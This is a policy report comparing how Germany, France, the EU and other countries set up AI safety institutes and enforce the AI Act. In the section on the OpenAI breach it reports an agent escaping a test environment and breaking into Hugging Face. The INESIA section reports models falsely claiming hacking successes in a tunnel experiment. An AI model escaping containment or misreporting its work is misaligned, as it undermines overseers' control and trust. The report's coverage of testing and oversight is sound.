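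In the same speech he called AI safety "non-negotiable", along with data protection and civil rights. He complained that Europe wrote too many detailed rules long before the innovations they covered existed. He said Europe should move from "a culture of blocking risks to a culture of enabling progress", and that this would make risk management more effective.

Wildberger did not explain how. Simpler rules could leave companies and officials more time for the serious risks, and for many products it is reasonable to wait until something goes wrong before writing a rule. Waiting is riskier with a powerful model that anyone can download. He wanted more freedom mainly for industry and research, and stronger protection for consumers' personal data. That distinction is useful for privacy but less so for frontier models, because the same model may be used in a factory and on a teenager's phone.

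Wildberger (2026) developed the argument in the Bundestag on 20 March 2026, in *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*. He described a young founder from Munich whose AI made production processes up to 20 per cent more efficient. Her first customer was an American company, he said, because the legal framework in the US was faster and the product was easier to put into use there. He argued that if Germany regulated away every risk in advance, others would set the standards, and Germany would lose the chance to build its own products and put its values into them.

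Wildberger also told the Bundestag that safety was "our moat" and not a brake. He expected trustworthiness to become a decisive competitive advantage in healthcare, public administration and industry. British ministers made a similar case for their institute, but Wildberger meant something broader and less technical by safety. He had just spoken about children who leave their thinking to chatbots, and he did not mention hacking or loss of control in the speech.

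Trustworthiness protects a company from competitors only if customers will pay for it or the law keeps less trustworthy products out. A hospital might well pay more for a system whose maker can show how it was tested. But according to Wildberger, the Munich founder's first customer chose speed.

### One law, many authorities

That March speech was about enforcing the AI Act. The Act applies directly in every EU country, but each government has to name the authorities that will enforce it. Wildberger's law for this is the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act (KI-MIG). He presented the draft in February 2026, and by August Pralle and colleagues were describing it as the law that designates Germany's authorities.

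Wildberger promised not to create an "AI super-authority" with a huge overhead. The authorities that already check products in a given sector also check the AI in them, so a company that makes medical scanners, for example, can keep dealing with the officials it knows. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) supports these authorities from a new coordination and competence centre. Wildberger also gave it what he called an innovation policy task. Its work includes:

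- keeping the application of the AI Act uniform across the different authorities
- running a "real-world laboratory", in which companies can try out new AI applications with legal certainty
- operating a help desk for companies that have to comply with the Act
- receiving complaints from members of the public about violations

Table.Media's *AI oversight in Germany* (2026) reports that academics and industry representatives warned that so many authorities could cause friction and enforce the law inconsistently. If a company sells the same image recognition system to lift makers and medical device makers, one authority might accept its safety documents while another asks for more. A large company can hire lawyers to deal with both, but a start-up may give up one of the markets, which is the opposite of what Wildberger wants.

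Wildberger answered that the BNetzA would ensure uniform application. He added that any further centralisation had to comply with the constitution, which leaves much of the enforcement of federal law to the states. Sector authorities also know their products, and a new central office would have needed time to learn about lifts and scanners. Much depends on whether the BNetzA can settle a disagreement or only advise on it, which he did not address in the speech.

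The law matters for the institute because the BNetzA also provides the institute with safety expertise. The agency helps enforce the AI Act, helps companies innovate under it, and studies whether frontier models might escape human control. Different staff can do these jobs, but their managers have to decide which comes first when experts are scarce. The institute has no innovation programme of its own yet, but one of the two agencies behind it has one.

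### The OpenAI breach of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share AI models and code. The separate incident at the British institute that month was not yet public when Wildberger gave an interview to Reuters on 30 July.

He called it "very alarming" that the agent had acted autonomously and got into other systems, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026). He saw the crucial question as how far people could keep control of such systems. He wanted stronger safeguards, and he wanted Europe to become self-sufficient in AI much faster, with its own frontier systems.

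The breach is good evidence for the first demand but weaker evidence for the second, because a European company's agent could escape from a test just as an American one did. A company rushing to catch up might also test less carefully. Wildberger's stronger reasons for self-sufficiency were that Europeans have little insight into what foreign models can do, and that foreign suppliers might restrict access at short notice.

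The second reason had a recent example in mid-June, when American authorities blocked companies outside the United States from accessing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the company's most powerful model. In *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026), Jörg Bienert, who runs the Center of Sovereign AI and co-founded the German AI association, described the block as a wake-up call and said that European companies, public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure had to take the risk seriously. Bienert has an interest in the matter, since the association coordinates a German rival to such models. The Greens, an opposition party, also referred to American action on Anthropic's models in a Bundestag motion, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, which called for a more competitive and sovereign European AI sector.

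Wissing had worried about depending on autocracies, but less than two years after he left the ministry's digital brief, German politicians were worried about depending on the United States, their most important ally. A German institute might warn ministers that an American model is dangerous, or that German hospitals rely on it too heavily, but it cannot supply a replacement if the US government cuts off access.

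Wildberger thought Europe also needed many more data centres. He said energy was more expensive in Germany than in some other markets, but not prohibitively so, and "good money can still be made". He asked why more European companies were not investing and wanted them to be more willing to take financial risks. Some of the data centres would presumably train the kind of systems he had just called alarming.

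His tone changed further in September. *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026) reported on 3 September that he wanted international oversight of AI, modelled on that of nuclear technology, in response to recent incidents with AI agents. "The risks are real," he said. By the end of the month he was demanding more safety from AI companies (*Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen*, 2026).

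An international authority is hard to reconcile with his complaint about rules made in advance, because inspectors under the nuclear model check what a country is doing with its uranium before anything goes wrong. The two positions are compatible if he wants light rules for ordinary products, such as the Munich founder's factory software, and strict international control of the few most dangerous systems. The difficult task would then be deciding which systems are that dangerous, and Germany would need good testers to take part in the decision.

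### Opportunities as well as risks

The government wanted the institute to assess opportunities as well as risks from the start. The day after the announcement, however, Wildberger described a more urgent need for leading experts who could quickly test new models such as Claude Mythos and advise the government, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

Pralle and colleagues report that, according to the official announcement, the institute's tasks when it opened still included evaluating the opportunities that advanced models bring for Germany, as well as strengthening the country's resilience in AI.

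The government has not said exactly what assessing opportunities would involve. In cybersecurity, it might need little extra work, because a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help either an attacker or the hospital. Testers could use the same experiment to advise on both the risk and the opportunity.

Outside cybersecurity, the work would be quite different. To find out whether a model makes a machine-building company in Swabia more productive, researchers would have to watch its staff use the model for months and compare them with colleagues who don't use it. An economist would be more useful for this than an expert in breaking safeguards.

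An institute can also assess an opportunity without promoting it. If it reported that a fashionable model did nothing for productivity, it would be doing its job, even if the model's seller was disappointed. The official aim is evaluation, which is more modest than the American centre's duty to enhance innovation. Whether the aim stays modest probably depends on who defines the questions in the second phase, and growth is one of the BMDS's main purposes.

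### The reported prosperity institute

The government may have more ambitious long-term plans to give the institute a dual mandate, according to the announcement of *An AI Safety and Prosperity Institute for Germany?*, a public discussion at the Hertie School in Berlin. The hosts, Safe AI Germany and the school's AI Policy Initiative, mentioned plans to pair the institute with a "Prosperity Institute" that would track AI's effects on jobs, value creation and competitiveness.

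The government's descriptions of the institute, at least as dpa, Invest in Berlin, and Pralle and colleagues relay them, mention opportunities and a broader second phase but no prosperity institute. In late October the government still had no concrete long-term plans. Officials may have discussed a prosperity institute, but there is little reason to think they have decided on one.

The hosts of the Berlin event argued for combining AI safety and innovation on the grounds that safety is a precondition for prosperity, and pointed out that European companies often lack access to adequate cyber defence. If criminals used AI to stop production at a car parts supplier for two weeks, for example, the security failure would cause economic damage. An institute that understood both security and the economy could tell ministers which weaknesses would cost the country most.

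Another argument is that safety tests can help forecast economic change. Tests of how long a model can work on a software project without help give evidence about the future of programming jobs as well as about hacking. *Künstliche Intelligenz, digitale Wertschöpfung und die Zukunft der Lohnarbeit*, by the Wirtschaftsrat, a business association close to Wildberger's party, the CDU, warns that value creation depends less and less on human working time. German pensions and health insurance rely heavily on contributions from wages, so a finance minister would want to know early if AI was about to replace much paid work. Wildberger made a related point in March, saying that machines do not buy food or go on holiday, and that growth would not lead to prosperity if the gains from AI did not reach people.

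In July 2026, Bitkom called for preparations for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with very strong abilities across a wide range of tasks. In *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026), Bitkom considers AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, and Germany poorly prepared for the effects on its economy, society and security.

But in its paper on the institute a month earlier, Bitkom had argued for "mission discipline", which meant leaving competitiveness to other parts of government so that the institute could resist political capture.

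Some of those other bodies already exist. The Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, a separate expert commission on competition and AI, looked for practical ways to help Germany and Europe get ahead while keeping markets fair and open, according to economy minister Katherina Reiche's foreword to its *Abschlussbericht*. The Federal Employment Agency has a research institute that studies how technology changes jobs. However, the commission has finished its work, and labour economists cannot easily test an unreleased model.

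Sharing results would solve most of that problem. The institute could tell the labour economists that models now complete week-long programming tasks, and the economists could work out what this means for employment. Neither would need to join the other's organisation, but someone would have to make sure the results were passed on.

Access to models is another reason to keep the two apart. Developers may already hesitate to share secrets with an institute close to regulators, and an American developer might be just as reluctant if the same institute advised Germany on competing with American companies. The developer would have to trust that nothing it disclosed about an unreleased model would help a German rival.

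Wählisch warns that without safeguards for its independence, the German institute could become "an extension of industrial policy". Bitkom's plan does not entirely remove this danger, because it would attach the institute to the BMDS, whose minister is also trying to attract AI companies. Bitkom chose the ministry for clear leadership and quick decisions. It also expects some economic benefit from safety work. It credits the British institute with strengthening Britain's leading position in AI, and hopes a German one will promote innovation-friendly standards internationally.

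### Soofi S, Nvidia and the Munich data centre

Germany's industrial measures are further along than its plans for a broader institute. In February 2026 an underground "AI factory", a large data centre for training and running AI, opened in Munich. Min, in *Germany is embracing AI 'at full speed'*, wrote that it was meant to give Germany a sovereign AI industry. Deutsche Telekom built it with the American chip company Nvidia, and they put the investment at €1 billion when they announced the project. That is more than thirteen times the €75 million a year that Bitkom wants for the institute in the long run, although the €1 billion is a one-time investment by companies, not annual public spending.

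The following month, a German research consortium began to train a language model called Soofi S at Telekom's centre. Training ran for several weeks on up to 1,024 graphics processors and covered 27 trillion tokens of text and code. Researchers from six institutes and two start-ups took part, and they announced the model in mid-June, at about the time of the American block on Claude Fable 5.

Companies can download Soofi S and run it on their own computers, so no foreign supplier can switch it off or see the data they put into it. Ermisch reports that it did better than similar models on German-language tasks, but he was writing for deutschland.de, a website produced in cooperation with the Foreign Office, which has an interest in presenting German technology well. Even if it outperforms similar models, Soofi S is still far from the frontier, where Wildberger wants Europe to compete. The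 leading American developers train on many times more processors.

Soofi S could also be useful for safety research because the consortium publishes the training data and methods as well as the model. Developers such as Mistral and DeepSeek also let people download models, but Ermisch notes that their training data is not transparent. If Soofi S behaved strangely, a tester could look for the cause in its training data, which is impossible with a closed American model. The institute could also practise its methods on Soofi S without asking a company for permission, though it would learn less about the most dangerous abilities, which a smaller model probably lacks.

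In October 2026 the federal government and Nvidia signed a joint declaration of intent on "industrial physical AI", which means AI that works in the physical world, for instance by guiding a robot on a production line. *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin* (Daws, 2026) reports that they signed it at the Invest in Germany Summit in Berlin. Germany has strengths in this area, including its manufacturers' expertise and data. A declaration of intent is usually much less binding than a contract, so the value of this one will depend on what the two sides do next.

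The agreement also shows that Germany can expect only limited independence in the near future. Soofi S reduces the need for American models, but the Munich data centre depends on American chips. This dependence fits Wildberger's definition of sovereignty only if Germany could choose another supplier, and the most advanced AI chips have few suppliers.

These projects will create new things to protect. Daniel Privitera, who heads the KIRA Center, and Monika Schnitzer, who chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, argued that Germany should plan for this from the start by making security an integral part of every new infrastructure measure, including its technology and organisation (Privitera and Schnitzer, 2025). For a data centre, that might mean setting up controls on who can copy model weights before the first valuable model arrives. This joins safety and industrial policy more directly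 than a second mandate for the institute would, because whoever funds the data centre would also have to pay for its security.

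## What do France and the European Union have?

France has an AI safety institute called INESIA, in which four existing public bodies work together, much as two agencies do in Germany's institute. The European Union has the AI Office, which has been able to demand access to models and fine the companies that make them since 2 August 2026.

### How France built its institute

In *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, the Institut Montaigne, a think tank, proposed a national AI authority that would evaluate the most advanced AI and help companies manage their risks, starting with an evaluation centre in 2024. It complained that France was late, as Britain, the United States and Singapore had all announced institutes at the end of 2023.

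France began with a smaller step, a joint programme on AI evaluation. LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, announced on 23 May 2024, two days after the Seoul statement, that it had agreed to set up the programme with the computer science research institute Inria (LNE, 2024). The two organisations hoped that the programme's methods would help to apply the EU's AI Act.

Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, inaugurated INESIA on 31 January 2025. The full name translates as the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. Its members are:

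- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria
- LNE, which had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems
- PEReN, a team at the economy ministry that gives regulators technical help with digital companies

Two other parts of government steer INESIA together, so both national security and business growth shape its direction. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) coordinates security policy for the prime minister. The Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), in the economy ministry, supports French businesses.

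INESIA is not a separate legal entity, as Wählisch notes, so it presumably cannot employ people or sign contracts in its own name. A developer that wanted a confidentiality agreement before showing INESIA a model would have to sign one with a member body or a ministry. As in Germany, using existing staff allowed a quick start, though they may have to balance an urgent model test against their other work. In Inria's interview *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, two of its experts said the four bodies had been working on these subjects for more than a year before the launch.

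LNE (2025) lists three missions for the French institute: evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. The third is unusual, as British officials keep testing separate from regulation. The French institute is meant to help apply the AI Act, although it cannot penalise anyone under it.

LNE also wrote that INESIA would help place France "among the world leaders in AI". The institute receives support from France 2030, the state's investment plan. Chappaz's argument was closer to the British one. According to Indiplomacy, she said understanding the models would build trust and let everyone use AI with confidence.

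The French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a dossier on making France an AI power, made the same link between the institute and trust. It also called INESIA "une première en Europe" (a European first), but Britain had opened its institute more than a year earlier, so the claim only makes sense for national institutes inside the EU.

### The Paris summit

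The French government announced INESIA days before the AI Action Summit, which Paris hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit was the third in the series that began at Bletchley, and the hosts had replaced "safety" in its title with "action".

Much of the summit was commercial. La French Tech's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) advertised an official Business Day on 11 February at Station F, a Paris start-up campus, with meetings to encourage contracts and investment in start-ups. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in AI in France. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion across Europe, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

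Safety was still on the programme. The French government's list of results includes a new security ranking of AI systems, alongside a comparison of the energy use of more than 200 models, a database for research on a type of brain tumour and satellite data for flood warnings. ANSSI presented a paper on cyber risk that 19 international partners and the other three members of INESIA had signed. The paper dealt with attacks on AI systems, whereas the governments at Bletchley had worried more about the harm that the most capable models might do to others.

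JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he criticised European digital rules in particular, speaking to an audience that included the people who had written them.

About 60 countries and organisations, including France, Germany, China, India and the EU, signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vance's speech suggests that the Americans disliked the whole approach to governance, while the British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain renamed its AI safety institute three days later.

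Britain's objection is partly justified. The declaration called for AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, but it also covered jobs, energy and access for poorer countries. It did not commit anyone to testing a model. France had just created an institute that could run such tests, but gave it a small role at a summit mainly about other things.

### What INESIA has published

INESIA presented its work at a public science day on 7 December 2026. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes four subjects:

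- how much models can contribute to a cyberattack
- AI agents
- sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry that models might share
- manipulation of information

For the last of these, the testers measure how closely models' answers match narratives in public debate. They might, for example, ask a chatbot about a false story that a foreign government is spreading and see whether it repeats or corrects the story. The results help French officials detect foreign manipulation campaigns.

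The list does not include loss of control. The work on agents is the most likely to cover it, but ANSSI describes that work in the same words as the work on cyberattacks, so it is hard to tell how much the institute studies agents that act against their operators' wishes.

The most substantial publication that day was ANSSI, Inria and PEReN's technical report on hacking. The testers gave models a replica of a road tunnel, and the models took control of its fans (Boero, 2026, *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*). In a real tunnel, the fans clear smoke during a fire. The testers also worked with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The models' results were poor about as often as they were impressive, and the models sometimes reported successes that had not happened.

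The false claims also matter for defenders. ANSSI expects advanced models to help find software flaws quickly, but a security team that received fifty reports of flaws, many of them imaginary, could lose days checking them. An attacker would also lose time checking false reports but needs only one correct one.

Three of INESIA's members also worked with CNIL, the data protection authority, on a free testing tool called PANAME. Lausson (2026) explains in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that the tool attacks a model to find out whether it has memorised personal data. ChatGPT, for example, once reproduced memorised data when it was made to repeat the word "poem". A hospital that had trained a model on patients' letters could use such a tool before giving anyone else access to the model. Such testing is ordinary consumer and patient protection, which Bitkom wanted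 the German institute to leave to others.

For 2027, INESIA plans to improve its evaluation methods, follow the diagnosis of incidents and cooperate more closely with foreign institutes. It also wants France to have "sovereign" skills in adversarial methods, meaning its own experts at breaking AI systems and their safeguards.

Inria has started a separate €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems, as LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reported in October. By comparison, the state put €1.1 billion into the 2023–2025 phase of its national AI strategy, which aimed to spread AI through the economy. The state launched that phase without a prior evaluation, according to a report published by Vie publique, the government's public information site.

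President Macron devoted a whole defence council to AI on 14 October 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, compared this level of attention with that given to nuclear weapons and space. She also pointed out that, almost two years after the EU's deadline, the National Assembly had still not debated in full session a cybersecurity bill on which many companies' security duties depended. In November Macron invited European researchers and industry figures to the Élysée to discuss AI security, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

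France may also want influence from this work. According to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), France is far behind the United States and China in building models and is trying to gain influence in AI security instead, mainly through INESIA's expertise. Sunak had a similar hope for Britain in 2023. One day of publications is not enough for INESIA to compete with the British institute's record, but other governments would want to read work like the tunnel experiment.

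### The AI Office and its rules

The Commission created the AI Office in early 2024 with five units. One was for AI safety and another for regulation and compliance. The other three dealt with robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, and uses of AI for the benefit of society. The office therefore had to both promote and regulate AI from the beginning. It also represents the EU in the international network of institutes.

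Its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, likewise advises on both the testing and evaluation of general-purpose models and on innovation and adoption, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities.

The AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also document their models for the authorities and for companies that build products on them, although the Act exempts many open-source models from this documentation duty.

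The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of training text. A model trained on 27 trillion tokens, as Germany's Soofi S was, would cross the line at about 62 billion parameters:

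6 × (62 × 10⁹) × (27 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵

The threshold is easy to apply but crude. A company with better methods might build a similarly capable model using less computing power, so the Commission can also designate a model based on what it can do.

A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. It must then assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's examples of these risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control. These examples cover more than the British institute's work, and much more than the American centre's list of demonstrable risks.

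Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the law. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law, but has to show in another way that it complies.

### From a conversation to a fine

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a new model can help criminals attack power grids and that its developer has done little to reduce the risk. The office would normally start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which its staff question the company's experts and suggest improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of guidance for companies, calls this the "first tool of choice".

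If talking does not settle the matter, the Act gives the Commission four further steps, which the AI Office carries out:

1. **Documents.** It can demand the company's technical documentation, safety test results and other information. Refusing is punishable by itself, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out, even if the model turns out to be harmless.
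2. **Evaluation.** If the documents are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A warning from the scientific panel can prompt such a test. The company may have to provide access through its normal programming interface or by deeper means, including the source code.
3. **Corrective measures.** It can require the company to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk. In the power grid case, that might mean better filters on requests about industrial control systems. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
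4. **Fines.** The maximum is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Below €500 million in turnover, the fixed sum applies, so a start-up with sales of €50 million could in theory be fined almost a third of that. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, which should prevent this in most cases. For the largest developers, losing access to the European market would probably hurt more than the fine.

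The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. OpenAI and Anthropic must therefore legally give the AI Office access to their models if it makes a valid request, while their cooperation with the British institute is voluntary. But the Act does not require the office's approval before a developer releases a model. The office may know for months that a powerful model is coming and still have little evidence of what it can do when it is released.

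Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), published just before the Commission's powers changed, explains that for the first year the Commission could not formally investigate providers, order corrective measures or fine them. Instead, it received information from providers and held dialogues with them, and said it would continue these, perhaps more intensively, after gaining the new powers.

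| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to investigate and fine those providers; labels for deepfakes and notices on chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 to comply |
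| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The dialogues are the best-documented use of the AI Office's position so far. In September 2026, *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (Levy, 2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing two leading American models under the Act. The article appeared on a small news site and is weak evidence of a formal procedure. The Act gives the testing power to the Commission, so ENISA could have been helping the AI Office or working under a voluntary arrangement, and in either case a fine would still be two steps away.

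The office also needs enough people to use its powers. Its right to demand a model's test results is of little use if its staff can't interpret them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has sought outside help by opening confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

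### Simpler rules and more AI

The EU began to loosen some of its plans during the Paris summit. On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke, the Commission proposed in its work programme to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a draft law that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. The Commission saw no prospect of an agreement on the directive. Vance's speech cannot have caused the proposal, because work on it must have started earlier.

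In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The AI part delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which are mostly those used for specific purposes in areas such as employment, education and policing. The original proposal made the delay depend on whether technical standards were ready.

The EU has since adopted the AI part. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies and standards bodies needed more time, and it is hard to comply with a rule when there is no written standard for testing compliance. But a woman rejected by a biased hiring system in 2027 will have less protection than she would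 have had under the original law.

The same package contains the new ban on AI-generated sexual abuse material. The Commission had already faced this problem in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the social network X, some of it linked to X's AI tool, Grok. The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act.

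The omnibus did not delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The office now also enforces the transparency rules and prohibitions for AI systems from the same provider as the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover most of the rest. A company like OpenAI, which sells a chatbot based on its own model, can therefore deal with one office in Brussels instead of 27 governments for much of this enforcement. This part of the simplification is the most likely to help safety, because the same office can examine both the model and the product.

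Other measures are meant to get Europeans to use more AI. A planning document from the Council of the EU includes a challenge to find new medicines with AI and a European network of experts on using AI in healthcare. The network would write guidelines on checking that a system works in a particular hospital and on monitoring it afterwards. It combines adoption with safety better than most of the speeches do. A doctor who sees that a scanner's software works on her own patients has a good reason to use it, and the same check would expose software that doesn't work.

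The delays to the high-risk rules largely did not affect frontier models, so the EU gave European industry some relief while keeping its powers over the most capable systems.

### Elsewhere in the EU

Some other member states have created or chosen public bodies to supervise AI, and these can easily be mistaken for AI safety institutes. Spain established its supervisory agency, AESIA, by royal decree in August 2023, before Britain opened its institute. Italy's AI law of September 2025 gave supervision to the country's digital and cybersecurity agencies. These bodies mainly enforce rules on companies and their products, and testing frontier models is not their central task.

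## How do the institutes' mandates compare?

Of the five main bodies in Europe and the United States, only the EU's AI Office can legally compel developers to act. Britain's institute has the largest published testing budget, and the American centre has the strongest duty to help its own country's companies compete. The table also covers five institutes elsewhere, and a dash marks an omitted detail.

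| Body | Founded | Parent body and legal form | Risks covered | Economic tasks | Enforcement powers | Source of model access | Staff and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (AISI) | November 2023 | Cabinet Office (2026); part of government, no law of its own | Hacking, chemical and biological misuse, crime, loss of control | None assigned | None | Voluntary agreements | Over 100 technical experts (October 2026); £66 million a year (June 2026) |
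| US (CAISSI) | November 2023 (announced) | NIST, in the Commerce Department; office within an agency | "Demonstrable" national security risks; flaws in adversaries' models | Support US innovation, resist foreign rules, lead on standards | None | Voluntary agreements | About a dozen staff (autumn 2024); $10 million a year (2026) |
| Germany (DE-AISI) | June 2026 (decided); August 2026 (opened) | Digital and interior ministries; no legal form yet | Mainly hacking and loss of control | Assess AI's opportunities | None | Not published | Not published (October 2026) |
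| France (INESIA) | January 2025 | Defence secretariat and economy ministry; network of four bodies | Hacking, AI agents, biology and chemistry, information manipulation | None assigned, but a business directorate helps steer it | None | Not published | Not published |
| EU (AI Office) | Early 2024 | European Commission; one of its departments | Systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights | Innovation policy and AI adoption | Demand documents, test, order corrections, fine | Legal right since August 2026 | Over 125 staff (2025) |
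| Japan | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Safety of advanced AI | – | None | – | – |
| Canada | 2024 | Innovation ministry | Safety of advanced AI | – | None | – | C$50 million over five years (2024) |
| South Korea | 2024 | State electronics research institute (ETRI) | Safety of advanced AI, including synthetic content | – | None | – | $1.8 million a year for synthetic content research (2024) |
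| Singapore | 2024 | Research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Safety of advanced AI | – | None | – | – |
| India | 2025 (announced) | IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission; network of research partners | – | – | None | – | – |

Staff figures depend on who is counted. The British figure covers only technical experts, while Bitkom puts the institute's total staff at over 250.

The institutes outside Europe and the US also advise without enforcing, but they work under different laws. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that Canada had set up an institute by February 2025, but its proposed AI and Data Act had failed in a parliamentary committee. South Korea passed an AI Basic Act in December 2024. A Korean tester who finds a serious fault may therefore be able to cite a legal duty, though another body has to enforce it.

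### Which bodies count as institutes?

Researchers disagree about which bodies count as AI safety institutes. Araujo and colleagues treated a lack of regulatory powers as a defining trait of the first institutes, and the law firm Burges Salmon repeated this in its summary of their work. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* similarly describes the institutes as independent of direct regulatory power. But Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* counts the EU AI Office as an institute and notes that it is the only one with regulatory authority.

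Including the AI Office is useful in practice because a study that defines institutes as bodies without powers cannot show whether powers would help.

The lists of countries also differ. Wählisch includes India, Kenya and the EU but not China, while Bitkom includes China but not the other three. Bitkom's list appears in a footnote to its proposal that the German institute coordinate closely with its counterparts abroad. Taken literally, the proposal would have the German institute coordinate closely with China's, but Bitkom does not discuss what that would involve.

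The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, instead sorts institutes by how governments built them. It says Britain, the United States and Japan started from scratch, although the last two moved more slowly, while the EU expanded existing institutions. This groups the British and American institutes together, although their budgets differ greatly and the American one is an office inside a much older agency. But it does identify a choice that Germany and France also had to make, between starting a new institute and expanding existing institutions.

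### New teams and borrowed staff

According to the Centre for Future Generations, expanding an existing institution can produce a more comprehensive body, but also a more bureaucratic one that needs more resources. France and Germany relied more on existing institutions than the EU did, leaving the experts in their old agencies.

The British institute can assign its own staff to work on an unreleased model, whereas INESIA has to borrow specialists from its members. But the staff of one member, ANSSI, already know how French networks are defended, which a new team would have to learn.

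UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises INESIA's published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power and experts. INESIA recommends first asking what decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what that person does next, then running a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. This is sensible for any evaluator, but particularly for an institute like INESIA that has to borrow its staff.

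Germany could also choose work that needs fewer people than running a large laboratory. Wählisch suggests that its institute might advise German authorities on how to challenge assessments by AI companies or foreign institutes. If a developer reported that its model had failed every hacking test, for example, a few good specialists could check whether the tests had given the model enough time and the right tools.

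A single laboratory is also easier for a minister to redirect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the British institute's resilience as "strained" because it has no basis in legislation and politicians changed its scope within 15 months. The paper finds some protection in Inspect, the institute's testing software, because anyone can keep using it whatever happens to the institute. France's arrangement might survive a change of government better in one respect, because INESIA's four members would still exist and employ the experts even if a minister abolished INESIA.

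### National security or wider social harm?

Suppose a model is good at hacking and also gives worse medical advice to people who write in broken English. The American centre and the British, French and German institutes would be interested in the hacking. The AI Office could look at both problems if the poor advice was widespread enough to count as a systemic risk to fundamental rights.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when Britain renamed its institute, it removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope, leaving the people affected with fewer ways to contest how AI treats them. The immediate loss was probably modest, since the institute could never have ordered a developer to correct a bias. But those people lost a team that had access to unreleased models and might have found the bias early.

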